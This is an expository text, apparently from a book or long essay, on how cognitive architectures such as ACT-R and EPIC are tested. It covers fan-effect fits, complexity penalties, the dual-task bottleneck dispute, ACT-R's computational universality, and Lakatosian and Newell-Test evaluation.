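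Anderson and colleagues denied that estimating parameters lets a modeller fit any pattern of data, but they thought the best response to Roberts and Pashler was "simply eliminating parameter estimation". They described their own fan result as "postdiction", meaning that they had the data before they fitted the model. To predict the result, they would have needed values for I and F beforehand. Their estimates were close to those from Anderson and Reder's earlier work, and their value for I, 597 milliseconds, is a reasonable time for reading a few words and pressing a key. F is harder to set in advance because it has varied substantially between ACT-R models. However, they found that F is usually close to 0.35 × e^τ seconds, where τ is the retrieval threshold, so a modeller who estimates τ from people's failures to remember has little freedom left in choosing F.

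Fixing I and F in advance would test whether the model predicts the right number of milliseconds, which the correlation does not measure. It would not make the test of the curve's shape harder, because I and F do not affect the shape. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that fixing the parameter values still leaves the modeller free to choose the rules and chunks.

### Penalties for complexity

Statisticians had a different reason to distrust good fits. A flexible model can match both the underlying pattern and the random error in the data, which is called *overfitting*. For example, a model with a separate parameter for each of the table's twelve conditions would fit any set of averages perfectly. But if the experimenter repeated the study, the random errors would be different, and the model would probably predict the new averages worse than a simpler, roughly correct one.

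The usual remedy is to penalize complexity. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is 2k − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of free parameters and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best parameter values. Lower scores are better, so a model with five parameters beats a model with one only if its ln(L) is more than 4 higher. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, replaces 2k with k × ln(N), where N is the number of observations, so its penalty grows with the amount of data.

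Which model fits best can depend on the measure of fit. In *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019) made up data for ten conditions and compared two imaginary models, one with one parameter and the other with five. The larger model had the better correlation and the higher likelihood, while the smaller one had the smaller average squared error and did better on both AIC and BIC. A modeller who saw these results before choosing a measure could pick the one that favoured their preferred model. Lee and colleagues recommend that modellers who want to test a theory register the models and the measure before collecting data, though they would allow a change if the data broke one of the measure's assumptions.

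AIC and BIC also treat all parameters equally. In the fan model, changing I only moves all the response times up or down, whereas changing a weight alters their pattern. *Fitting Propensity of Factor Models*, by Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, discusses the same problem in statistical models that explain people's test answers by a few hidden variables. Earlier researchers had compared such models with different structures but the same number of parameters, and some structures fitted better because they could accommodate more kinds of data.

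### Flexibility and plausibility

A more direct approach is to find out which results a model can produce. *Parameter space partitioning* does this by dividing the possible parameter values into regions that each produce a different pattern of results. *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* applies it to models of the Iowa gambling task, in which people choose cards from decks with different gains and losses.

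In the fan experiment, a higher person fan, a higher place fan and more practice could each make people slower or faster, which gives eight possible patterns. ACT-R can produce only one of them, as long as the weights and F are positive and the decay rate is between 0 and 1. In 2015, Vladislav Veksler, Christopher Myers and Kevin Gluck proposed that modellers should report the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict, a method they called *model flexibility analysis*. In this simplified version, the fan model would score one eighth, which seems to make its good fit quite impressive.

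*Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (Evans, Howard and colleagues, 2017) showed that this proportion is an unreliable measure of complexity. It can fail even for nested models, where one is a special case of the other. For example, the fan model with equal weights is a special case of the one with free weights, so it can't be the more flexible of the two. Evans and colleagues preferred established methods such as cross-validation, which fits the parameters to part of the data and tests the model on the rest. They also recommended Bayes factors, which compare how probable each model made the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. This penalises flexibility, because a model that allows many results must assign less probability to each. But a Bayes factor only shows which model did better, and that model may still be poor.

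A better measure of complexity would not solve another problem with the score of one eighth. Nobody in 1985 thought it likely that people would get slower with practice, so the other seven patterns were possible but not plausible. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, made this objection to complexity measures in general. These measures show that a bad fit was possible, but a strong test requires that it was plausible. He proposed that researchers write down how plausible they find each outcome before considering the data (the *data prior*), and then compare this with the outcomes that the theory predicts.

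Suppose psychologists had agreed before the fan experiment that quadrupling practice might shrink the fan effect by anything from 0 to 75 per cent. ACT-R with a decay rate of 0.5 predicts 50 per cent. An accurate measurement close to 50 would be strong evidence, because most of the plausible outcomes would have contradicted the theory. If the modeller could choose any decay rate from 0.2 to 0.8, the prediction could be anything from 24 to 67 per cent, which is more than half of the plausible range, and the same measurement would be much weaker evidence. Someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible, and supporters and critics of a theory may disagree, but they would at least have recorded their disagreement before the results came in.

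### Generalisation tests

Another way to make failure plausible is to estimate parameters in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, compare this kind of *generalisation test* with joint model fitting as ways of checking whether a parameter stays the same across conditions. In joint fitting, the modeller fits one set of values to all the conditions together and compares the fit with that of a less constrained model. Robinson, Adelman and Yu argue that a generalisation test can be stronger because it is also sensitive to *misspecification*, where the equations have the wrong form.

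A likely source of misspecification in the fan model is its simplified formula with √n, which assumes that practice occurs at regular intervals. *Practice and Retention* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1999) points out that experiments on practice also involve forgetting, because there are gaps between sessions, and Pirolli and Anderson's participants had weekends off.

Suppose that, because of these gaps, retrieval time for a 1–1 sentence falls with n^0.3 instead of √n. People's full response times after 1, 4, 16 and 64 practices would then be 924, 813, 739 and 691 milliseconds. A modeller who assumes √n and has only the first two times can still fit them exactly, despite the wrong exponent, by raising I to 702 and lowering F′ to 223. But with these parameters the model predicts 757 milliseconds after 16 practices and 729 after 64, which are 18 and 38 milliseconds too slow. If the modeller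 had fitted all four times together, I and F′ would have been a compromise among them, and the errors would have been smaller and easier to overlook.

A model can also be used to predict results on a different task. In *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, Kwok, West and Kelly applied ACT-R's fan model to three more complex experiments, in which the sets of facts overlapped and people had to draw inferences. The results raised questions about whether people use search strategies to find facts in memory and about which memories count towards the fan.

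The original model counts only the sentences from the experiment, although participants surely knew other things about hippies and parks. If each participant already knew 20 facts about every person and place, and all of them counted, the fans in the experiment would range from 21 to 23 instead of from 1 to 3. Retrieval at the highest fan would then take only 6 per cent longer than at the lowest, not 2.1 times as long. The model's success therefore depends on leaving out those other memories, and the retrieval equations don't determine which ones to leave out.

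## Doing two tasks at once: ACT-R and EPIC explain the same data

A close fit is weak evidence for a mechanism if a model with the opposite mechanism fits just as well. Models built in ACT-R and EPIC fit the results of experiments in which people do two simple tasks at once equally closely. ACT-R lets only one production rule fire at a time. *A Computational Theory of Executive Cognitive Processes and Multiple-Task Performance* (Meyer and Kieras, 1997) introduced EPIC, which lets every matching rule fire, so it can choose two responses at the same moment.

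ACT-R and EPIC are similar in most other respects. Taatgen and Anderson write in *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* that EPIC's rule system also runs in 50-millisecond cycles, and that its sensory and motor processors can each do only one thing at a time. In *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) gave ACT-R perceptual and motor modules like EPIC's. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether central thought has a bottleneck.

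### The psychological refractory period

When people must respond separately to two stimuli in quick succession, the second response gets slower as the interval between the stimuli gets shorter. Psychologists call this the *psychological refractory period*. Pashler (1994) concluded from such studies that there is a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions, and probably in retrieving memories too.

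Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the stimulus, 150 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, or 350 in total. A tone sounds at time 0 and a circle appears 50 milliseconds later. If people can choose only one response at a time, the trial goes like this:

| Stage | Tone task (ms) | Circle task (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | 0–100 | 50–150 |
| Wait | none | 150–250 |
| Choose | 100–250 | 250–400 |
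| Respond | 250–350 | 400–500 |

The person responds to the circle 450 milliseconds after it appears, 100 milliseconds later than if they had done that task alone. If the circle appeared 100 milliseconds after the tone, the wait would be 50 milliseconds, and if it appeared 150 milliseconds after the tone, there would be no wait.

In EPIC, both choices could happen at the same time. But experimenters usually tell people to give the first task priority, so an EPIC modeller adds executive rules, which are ordinary production rules that coordinate the tasks. If these rules postpone the choice about the circle until 250 milliseconds, every entry in the table stays the same. In this model, the delay comes from a strategy that people should be able to drop when the instructions change.

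### Two tasks at almost full speed

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, a group that included Meyer and Kieras, tested this. Participants said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show whether a circle was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When the tasks came together, both stimuli appeared at once, neither task had priority, and fast correct answers earned money. The average response times for seven people, in milliseconds, were:

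| | Tone alone | Tone, both tasks | Circle alone | Circle, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 2 | 604 | 725 | 306 | 352 |
| Session 5 | 445 | 456 | 279 | 283 |

After about 2,000 trials of each task, the slowdown from doing both at once had fallen to 11 milliseconds for the tone and 4 for the circle, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Schumacher and colleagues thought a bottleneck should have slowed at least one task by 100 milliseconds or more.

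The same people then did a refractory-period session, with instructions always to answer the tone first. Responses to the circle became slow again at short intervals, and errors rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent. Schumacher and colleagues attributed the delay to strategy, since these people had just shown that they could respond without it. However, following the instruction would itself cause a large delay. Spoken answers took about 450 milliseconds, so when the circle appeared 50 milliseconds into the trial, a person who obeyed couldn't press the key until about 400 milliseconds after the circle, some 120 milliseconds later than usual. ACT-R would also need waiting rules to explain this, so the result isn't evidence for either architecture over the other.

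A third experiment used a harder pairing of positions and keys. By the last session, doing both tasks at once slowed five of the eleven new participants by an average of only 14 milliseconds, but still slowed four others by an average of 171. Schumacher and colleagues suggested that some people schedule tasks daringly and others cautiously, but they had no measure of strategy apart from the interference it was supposed to explain. People who were slower at the single tasks tended to show more interference, with a correlation of .81. A bottleneck could produce the same pattern, because someone who takes longer to choose one response delays the other for longer.

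### How ACT-R avoids the clash

Byrne and Anderson showed that ACT-R could reproduce the near-perfect result without giving up its bottleneck. With the average stage times that Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne, in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing* (2005), used for very experienced participants, a trial runs as follows:

1. From 0 to 50 milliseconds, one rule asks the visual and auditory modules to encode the circle and the tone.
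2. The visual module needs 50 milliseconds and finishes at 100. The auditory module needs 130 and finishes at 180.
3. From 100 to 150, a second rule turns the circle's position into a command to a finger. The key goes down 100 milliseconds later, at 250.
4. From 180 to 230, a third rule turns the tone into a command to speak. The microphone registers the voice at 280.

The rule system has been free for 30 milliseconds when the tone task requires it, so neither task is delayed. Schumacher's participants were slower, especially on the tone task, but the same explanation applies. Because the times vary from trial to trial, one rule is occasionally delayed by the other, so ACT-R predicts a very small average delay.

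The model also learns to do both tasks at once. At first it retrieves its instructions from memory and needs 13 steps for each task, which the rule system must handle one at a time. A mechanism called *production compilation* gradually merges successive rules until each task needs only one. In both the simulation and a later experiment with people, practice reduced the average slowdown from doing both tasks at once from about 50 milliseconds to about 10. The people had practised only six of the nine combinations of tone and position, yet they were just as fast on the other three. The model reproduced this too, because it had learned a separate rule for each tone and each position and none for the combinations. EPIC had no theory of learning with which to explain these results.

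### Removing the convenient offset

ACT-R's explanation depends on the two requests reaching the rule system at different moments. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry (2002), in *Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice*, therefore tried to make the requests arrive together. They made the circle task harder in some experiments, and in one they sometimes presented one stimulus 50 milliseconds before the other. According to *Dual-task Inference*, a page from Hazeltine's laboratory at the University of Iowa, after practice this interval changed the time between the two responses but not the response times. Hazeltine and colleagues concluded that the tasks no longer shared a bottleneck.

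In ACT-R, one well-practised task can delay another by at most 50 milliseconds, the time one rule takes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that Hazeltine's group had found a maximum delay of 50 milliseconds possible but 20 to 40 more likely. The 2005 paper gives the estimate as 20 to 30. Either range would make ACT-R's rule too slow, but the estimate came from a simulation that fixed the length of each stage and did not let the two tasks share the delay.

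Variation matters because it makes exact collisions rare. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne worked this out for an experiment in which the two tasks took almost equally long. Suppose each encoding takes from 65 to 195 milliseconds, with every value equally likely, and each rule takes exactly 50. Task B has to wait only if its encoding finishes within 50 milliseconds after task A's. If A finishes before 145 milliseconds, which has a probability of 8/13, B falls within the next 50 with a probability of 5/13 and then waits 25 on average. If A finishes later, the probability for B averages only 2.5/13, and the mean wait is 33.3. The expected delay is:

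8/13 × 5/13 × 25 + 5/13 × 2.5/13 × 33.3 = 8.4 milliseconds

People responded 19 milliseconds more slowly to the tone and 1 millisecond more slowly to the circle, an average of 10. The prediction doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions, since the expected delay stayed under 15 milliseconds for most of the alternatives tested.

Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne also simulated the experiment with the 50-millisecond intervals. When the tone came first, spoken responses were 14 milliseconds slower in people and 12 milliseconds slower in the model. The time between the two responses varied about equally in both, with an average standard deviation of 58 milliseconds. The match in variability is stronger evidence than a match between averages, but they had estimated the times for hearing and speaking after seeing the data, and they called their assumptions about variability "a bit arbitrary".

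The model wrongly spread the delay over both tasks, when in people almost all of it fell on the tone task. The modellers also explained the harder pairing of positions and keys by adding a rule that reverses the response people had practised first. This implies that people who learned the harder pairing first would later be slower with the natural one, which the modellers thought very unlikely. They doubted that their model was correct in every detail, and claimed only that the data did not rule out a brief bottleneck.

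### The dispute after 2002

Eric Ruthruff and colleagues also analysed perfect time-sharing and argued for a central bottleneck. They compared direct connections between a stimulus and a response to "jumper cables". Anderson and colleagues thought ACT-R might need such connections, because every response in the model passes through the rule system, which makes some interference unavoidable. But adding them would make ACT-R harder to refute, because if practised tasks can bypass the rule system, even finding no interference at all would no longer count against the bottleneck.

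Experimenters still disagreed about how much interference remains. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reported significant interference in two experiments designed to remove confounds in the earlier work, and attributed the interference to a limit on central capacity. *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006) found remaining interference in all four of its experiments but no evidence that a bottleneck caused it.

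*Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) kept ACT-R's bottleneck and extended the theory to multitasking in general. Each task is a *thread*, and the threads take turns using the rule system while their other work, such as looking or moving, goes on in parallel. For example, a driver's hands can turn the wheel while a rule for holding a conversation fires. One general mechanism settles conflicts over resources, so the theory needs no special executive processes, whereas an EPIC modeller has to write executive rules.

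The question is still open. *Psychology*, a university press release (Leonhardt, 2026), describes three experiments by Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach in which people practised a circle task and a tone task for up to twelve days. Even small changes to the practised tasks made people slower and less accurate. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of a hidden bottleneck. A few months later, Georgetown University announced a brain study whose researchers concluded that extensive experience can let people "escape the frontal bottleneck" when they sort things into categories. Both conclusions could be right if only some tasks can bypass the bottleneck.

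### Why behaviour may not identify the mechanism

Psychologists had known for decades that such a stalemate was possible. Varma cites mathematical results showing that architectures with opposite mechanisms can produce the same response times and errors. One is an argument Anderson published in 1978, during a dispute about whether mental images are like pictures or lists of statements.

Suppose people take longer to recognise a shape the further it has been turned from its usual position. They might be gradually rotating a mental picture, or they might be storing the shape's angle as a number and changing it in small steps. Either process would take longer for larger angles. More generally, if every picture corresponds to exactly one list, a process that works on lists can imitate any process that works on pictures by translating the list into a picture, performing the operation and translating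 the result back. If its steps take suitable amounts of time, the response times will match too. Behavioural experiments can therefore test a representation only together with the process that uses it.

James Townsend showed that the same problem affects serial and parallel processing. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts Saul Sternberg's 1966 study of short-term memory, in which people memorised a few items and then judged whether a test item was among them. Their response times rose in a straight line with the number of items, which suggested that they checked the items one by one.

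A parallel search can produce the same line if the items share a fixed capacity. Suppose a serial search takes 40 milliseconds per item on average, or 120 for three. A parallel search starts all three at once, each at a third of full speed. The first to finish takes 40 milliseconds on average. The other two then run at half speed, and the next finishes after another 40. The last runs at full speed and takes 40 more, so the average total is again 120. If an item's chance of finishing at any moment depends only on its current speed, and not on how long it has been running, the two searches also produce the same spread of times.

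The straight line does rule out some parallel searches, but not all of them. If the search always checked every item at full speed, one, two and three items would take 40, 60 and 73 milliseconds on average, and the line would flatten. The evidence on the refractory period seems similarly inconclusive. *Queuing Network Modeling of the Psychological Refractory Period (PRP)* notes that serial and parallel models have each explained many of the findings, and that each type also faces at least one experimental counterexample.

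### What narrows the choice

The mimicry arguments assume that a modeller can freely choose the processes and their speeds, but limits fixed beforehand remove some of that freedom. Taatgen and Anderson describe an EPIC model of people looking for a word in a computer menu. If the model finished judging each item before moving its eyes to the next, it would need 4 seconds to find the tenth item, but people need about 1.6. EPIC fixes the time for an eye movement and for a decision, so the modellers couldn't shorten those steps. They had to let the eyes move on while the model was still judging the previous item. The mismatch with human times ruled out the item-by-item model of the task, but not EPIC itself.

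New kinds of data also help tell models apart. Two models that predict the same average times may differ on how those times vary, how they change with practice, or how well people transfer to new combinations. Brain scans can add a further constraint. But a new measurement can separate two models only if their builders have committed to different predictions about it.

ACT-R is the more parsimonious theory, according to Taatgen and Anderson, two of its developers. A modeller can always make EPIC do things one at a time by adding waiting rules, but ACT-R can't fire two rules at once, so ACT-R is compatible with fewer results. That doesn't make the bottleneck real, but to refute it, EPIC's supporters would need a task that people complete faster than ACT-R's rules allow. Even that result would be evidence against ACT-R rather than for EPIC, since another parallel theory might explain it equally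 well.

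## What ACT-R rules out, and how it changes when it fails

It is unclear what could count against ACT-R, apart from people completing a task faster than its rules allow. Critics have long suspected that a modeller can program ACT-R to do anything. In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere, another of ACT-R's developers, answered them with examples of what it cannot do. An ACT-R model cannot press a button less than 100 milliseconds after a visual signal, or do a mental addition and a multiplication together as fast as either one alone. It cannot remember a long list of digits that arrive one per second unless it has learned memory tricks. People have the same limits, so Anderson and Lebiere counted these limits as successes for ACT-R.

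The computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli replied that such limits still allow an infinite variety of models, and compared architectures to programming languages. Nobody treats an algorithm's success as evidence for the language it was written in, and a successful task model may likewise be poor evidence for ACT-R.

### A universal computer made of chunks and rules

In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* (2009), Schultheis proved that ACT-R can calculate every function that a computer can. The proof uses a *Turing machine*, an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a control unit that reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a few states. For every combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing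 machines are *universal*, meaning they can imitate all the others. Computer scientists generally assume, without proof, that a universal machine can compute anything computable.

Schultheis chose a universal machine with 4 states and 6 symbols, so its table has 24 entries. In the ACT-R version, each cell of the tape is a chunk that records the cell's symbol and its two neighbours. The goal buffer contains the current cell and the current state. Suppose the machine is in state 2 and reads the symbol *a*, and the table says to write *b*, move right and enter state 3. Four rules carry out this step:

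1. One rule writes *b* into the cell in the goal buffer.
2. The next requests the right-hand neighbour from memory.
3. When that chunk arrives, another rule adds state 3 to it and records the old cell as its left-hand neighbour.
4. The last rule puts the new chunk into the goal buffer, where it becomes the current cell.

Each entry in the table needs its own version of these four rules, which makes 96 rules in all. Schultheis set the scale factor for retrieval times, F, to 100 milliseconds. A chunk with an activation of 0 then takes 100 milliseconds to retrieve, and the whole step takes about 300.

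Schultheis also built a universal computer in ACT-R as a *counter machine*, which stores whole numbers in registers and follows a list of instructions. Marvin Minsky had proved that two registers and three kinds of instruction are enough to compute anything computable. The first kind adds 1 to a register, the second jumps to a given place in the list, and the third checks a register, jumps if it contains 0 and otherwise subtracts 1. This ACT-R model keeps a single chunk in the goal buffer for the whole run and never retrieves anything from memory. The chunk has two slots for the registers and one for the label of the current instruction. Each instruction becomes one rule, or two if it has to check for 0.

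### One sum at many speeds

The two constructions matter because they take different amounts of time to compute the same thing. The ACT-R model that recalls 8 + 4 = 12 takes 304 milliseconds, 50 for a rule and 254 for the retrieval. A simple counter program could instead hold 8 in one register and 4 in another, and move the 4 across one unit at a time. Each unit takes three rules and the final check takes one more, so the program needs 13 rules, or 650 milliseconds. If the modeller adds a useless jump for each unit, the program takes 850 milliseconds. A Turing machine that needed 100 steps would take half a minute.

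Schultheis argued that a theory of the mind should only allow models that compute a function in about the time people need. It should also rule out models that do the reverse of what people do. For example, people who count up from 8 take longer to solve 8 + 4 than 8 + 2. An ACT-R model would take longer on 8 + 2 if it had a few extra rules that waste time whenever the second number is small. An architecture that allows both results doesn't explain why people show only one of them. Roberts and Pashler demanded to know which results a theory could not have fitted, and this argument extends their demand to a whole architecture.

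The two constructions don't establish Schultheis's suggestion that, in the worst case, ACT-R might be able to compute any function in any amount of time. A modeller can always slow a model down by adding rules, but speeding it up is harder because every rule takes 50 milliseconds. Very fast human responses could therefore still refute ACT-R, but slow ones hardly could.

The counter machine weakens even this limit, because its rules add and subtract using special statements that run ordinary program code. If modellers may use these statements freely, a single rule could run an entire program and produce any answer in 50 milliseconds.

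### Universality and compliancy

Newell would have considered universality a strength. He argued in 1980 that any system with human-level intelligence must be able to compute anything computable. People can learn air-traffic control and computer programming, although nothing in human evolution prepared them for either. A theory would be wrong if it implied that people couldn't carry out the steps of Schultheis's Turing machine by hand, since someone could do so with a pencil, a long strip of paper and the table of 24 entries.

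But people would do it slowly and make mistakes, so Anderson and Lebiere wanted a theory to be universal in principle and to break down in practice where people do. They pointed to ACT-R models of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. When these models have to recall several goals, memory failures make them depart from a well-learned method, and people go wrong at the same points. Forgetting would also disrupt a Turing machine whose tape consists of memories. If each retrieval succeeded with a probability of 0.99, only 37 per cent of runs with 100 retrievals would finish without an error. Forgetting would not affect the counter machine, because it keeps everything in the goal buffer.

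Schultheis therefore objects that ACT-R allows many ways of being universal, whereas people presumably have only one, with its own speeds and errors.

The psychologist Richard Young proposed replacing universality with *compliancy*. A model is compliant to the extent that the architecture's own mechanisms determine its behaviour. If a compliant model fits the data, much of the credit belongs to the architecture, but if the modeller had to override those mechanisms with special rules, the model's success or failure is due mostly to the rules. An architecture should then need only compliant models for tasks people find easy, and non-compliant ones for tasks they find hard. By this standard, the model that recalls 8 + 4 is fairly compliant, because ACT-R's memory equations determine much of its timing. The counter machine isn't, because it bypasses the memory module and does its arithmetic in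 ordinary code.

Young observed that people who have never used an architecture tend to underestimate how much it shapes a model. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman agree that the assumptions built into Soar and ACT-R encourage, and sometimes require, particular types of model. They also found that the two architectures sometimes impose extreme and opposite constraints where the human mind probably has more moderate ones. If so, some models that obey these constraints should fit human behavior badly, and those failures would be evidence against the architecture.

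Schultheis replied to Young that nobody had clearly written down which kinds of model fit the spirit of ACT-R, and that in any case the architecture itself should constrain the models, without a separate code of conduct for its users.

The complaint about the missing definition is fair. Anderson and Lebiere preferred Young's standard to their own, but acknowledged that it doesn't define what makes one model more compliant than another. A modeller can therefore wait until a model fails and then call it non-compliant. The other answer is less convincing, because if ACT-R's developers announced that no rule may run ordinary program code, that ban would be part of the theory even if the software didn't enforce it, and anyone could check whether a model obeyed it.

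### Hard core and protective belt

ACT-R's developers can also respond to a failure by changing the architecture. Whether this is good science depends on the change. The usual standard comes from Lakatos's account of *research programmes*, which are series of related theories that scientists develop over many years. Each programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its supporters will not give up and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they may revise when a prediction fails. *Imre Lakatos*, an introduction to these ideas, describes the belt as a defensive set of hypotheses that scientists produce for the occasion.

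Revising the belt can still be progress. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called a revision *theoretically progressive* if it lets the programme account for more phenomena, and *empirically progressive* if observations confirm its predictions. He called a programme pseudo-scientific if it only patches its failures.

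Newell used this argument to defend architectures against critics who considered them unfalsifiable. According to *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes* (Cooper, 2006), he replied that they were research programmes and should be judged by their cumulative growth, but he did not show that Soar had grown in the way Lakatos required. Cooper traced the development of Soar and ACT-R and found that both broadly followed Lakatos's pattern, though each had also undergone changes that were pseudo-scientific by his criteria. ACT-R had fewer of these changes than Soar. Soar's history therefore doesn't fully support Newell's defence.

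Applying Lakatos's standard requires knowing what belongs to the hard core. In a second analysis, in 2007, Cooper noted that ACT-R's developers had never divided the theory into a core and a belt. Schultheis identified the core with the "preconceived notions" that Anderson listed in 1976, such as the separation between factual knowledge and knowledge of how to do things. These notions have not changed since, whereas Soar's builders gave up two of their own central claims. Everything else in ACT-R belongs to the belt, including the formulas for choosing between rules or between chunks.

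On this reading, very little could refute ACT-R's core. The activation equations that explain the fan effect would be in the protective belt, so the developers could replace them after a failure and still call the result ACT-R. The bottleneck would also be in the belt, unless it follows from one of the 1976 notions. A critic who wants to test ACT-R should therefore specify a version and its parameter settings.

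### Versions of ACT-R

The belt has changed a great deal:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| ACT (1976) | Combines production rules with a memory based on activation |
| ACT* (1983) | Adds a theory of activation meant to be plausible for neurons, and a theory of how people learn rules |
| ACT-R (1993) | Derives its equations from the statistics of the environment, an approach called rational analysis (the "R") |
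| ACT-R 5 (by 2003) | Incorporates modules for perception and movement, and replaces the goal stack with a goal buffer |
| ACT-R 6 (by 2009) | Uses a new formula for a rule's utility, which determines which of several matching rules fires |

The *goal stack* was a list of unfinished goals. When a model completed one goal, the architecture automatically returned it to the previous one. Without the stack, a model has to retrieve earlier goals from memory and can forget them. This change looks progressive, since forgotten goals explain the errors in the Tower of Hanoi.

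Borrowing EPIC's modules for perception and movement also led to an unplanned change in ACT-R. Its developers realised that the goal and retrieval buffers should work more like the new sensory and motor buffers, and redesigned them. The demand for a more complete system changed the architecture, although no single experiment had refuted it.

To show that a new version explains more than the old one, its developers would have to rebuild the old models in it and confirm that they still fit. Schultheis found that they rarely did this. In the imaginary case of 8 + 4, people took 900 milliseconds and the model took 564. Suppose a developer repairs ACT-R by adding a 336-millisecond check after every retrieval. The addition model now fits exactly, but the check would also apply to the fan experiment, where everything apart from the retrieval took 597 milliseconds. If the check took 336 of these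 and the key press 210, only 51 would be left for reading the sentence, which is far too few. The developer would have to run the old fan model again to notice that it no longer fits.

### Thirty-five models, several architectures

Schultheis also reviewed every paper from 2007 or 2008 on ACT-R's website that presented a model, to see how modellers used ACT-R in practice. The 35 papers covered many aspects of thought, which seems to show that ACT-R can explain a lot, but 17 of them considerably changed the protective belt, for example by altering or adding a module. Some work published in 2008 still used ACT-R 4 or 5.

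Even models built in the same version of ACT-R could differ in their basic assumptions. ACT-R 6 had about 50 parameters, and its developers recommended general settings for only a few. Some parameters turn whole mechanisms on or off. Some models used base-level learning, which makes a fact easier to retrieve with practice, or the mechanism that learns new rules, while others used neither. Five such switches can define 32 different architectures.

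Given the 17 changes, nobody could count the 35 models as 35 successes for a single theory. Schultheis concluded that it was unclear how much the current version of ACT-R explained. The changes don't show that ACT-R was degenerating, though. A modeller who studies a new ability may need a new module, and Lakatos would call the module progress if it predicted further results. Schultheis did not judge the changes one by one, and the review covers only two years.

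### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere proposed the Newell Test, a set of 12 criteria for evaluating architectures as wholes. They adapted the criteria from lists Newell published in 1980 and 1990. A theory should behave flexibly, respond in real time, adapt to its environment, use vast amounts of knowledge, cope with the unexpected, combine different kinds of knowledge, use language and account for consciousness. It should also learn, explain how abilities develop in children and how they evolved, and correspond to the brain.

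Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R themselves, together with *classical connectionism*, a family of theories that model thought with simple neural networks. ACT-R's grades were:

- **Best:** real-time performance
- **Better:** flexible behaviour, adaptive behaviour, coping with the unexpected, learning
- **Mixed:** vast knowledge, combining knowledge
- **Worse:** language, consciousness, development, the brain
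- **Worst:** evolution

These grades rank a theory's performance on each criterion only against its performance on the others. Every theory receives one "best", four "betters" and so on, so even a theory that failed all 12 criteria would have a "best". Anderson and Lebiere chose this scheme because they did not think they could credibly judge a contest between their own theory, ACT-R, and a rival. They wanted to find out where each theory needed work. They cited Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, who used to say that the point was to learn how a theory was wrong and how to improve it.

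The grades therefore can't show that ACT-R is right, or even that it is better than connectionism. The list also omits the accuracy of a theory's predictions, because Newell's lists described what a mind must be able to do. Anderson and Lebiere later suggested giving accuracy half the weight.

Taatgen, in *Poppering the Newell test*, objected that the test rewards a theory for what it covers and gives too little weight to what it excludes. The title refers to Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. Taatgen distinguished two ways for a theory to fail. It may be unable to produce something people do, or it may allow something people never do. An unrestricted Turing machine can produce any behaviour, so it would fail constantly, but only in the second way.

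Taatgen proposed making several of the criteria stricter. A theory should predict how long people take and should not be able to predict any other time. It should distinguish tasks people can do straight after hearing the instructions from those that require training. For every piece of knowledge in a model, the modeller should show how a person could have learned it, or why everyone can be expected to have it. This last requirement would achieve much of what Young wanted from compliancy, and it is easier to check. The rules that waste time when the second number is small would fail it, unless someone could explain how people learn them.

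Taatgen also gave an example of something ACT-R rules out, a language in which the common verbs are regular and the rare ones irregular. In an ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense, the child can either recall a word's past tense or apply a general rule, such as adding "-ed". Recall works only for words the child meets often, so irregular forms such as "went" survive only if they are common.

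This is a real prediction, and such a language would be a counterexample. But the prediction may not be specific to ACT-R. Tadepalli pointed out that any system learning from imperfect data would need more examples to learn an exception than to follow the general pattern. Anderson and Lebiere replied that their model also did things most rivals did not, such as learning from words at their natural frequencies and without anyone correcting its mistakes. Those results are better evidence for ACT-R than the survival of common irregular verbs, which many theories would predict.

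### From many task models to one mind

A good architecture and good task models would still not be a model of the mind. If 100 psychologists each built an accurate ACT-R model of a different task, it might still be impossible to combine them into one model that performs all the tasks. One researcher trained in this tradition calls this the *task integration problem*, and had heard that in most architectures the models can't be combined because they are like separate programs with no way of communicating.

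Models built separately can conflict when they are combined. One modeller's rule produces the answer "one" whenever a low tone sounds, which works well in an experiment with no other task. In a combined model, the rule would also fire when a low tone sounded during mental arithmetic, unless someone added a condition about the current task. Another modeller may have stored numbers in a format that the arithmetic rules can't read. The models may also need different parameter values. The fan model used 890 milliseconds for F and Schultheis's machines used 100, but a single person presumably can't have both values. Threaded cognition offers a general way for two tasks to share ACT-R's modules, but it doesn't make their knowledge or parameters compatible.

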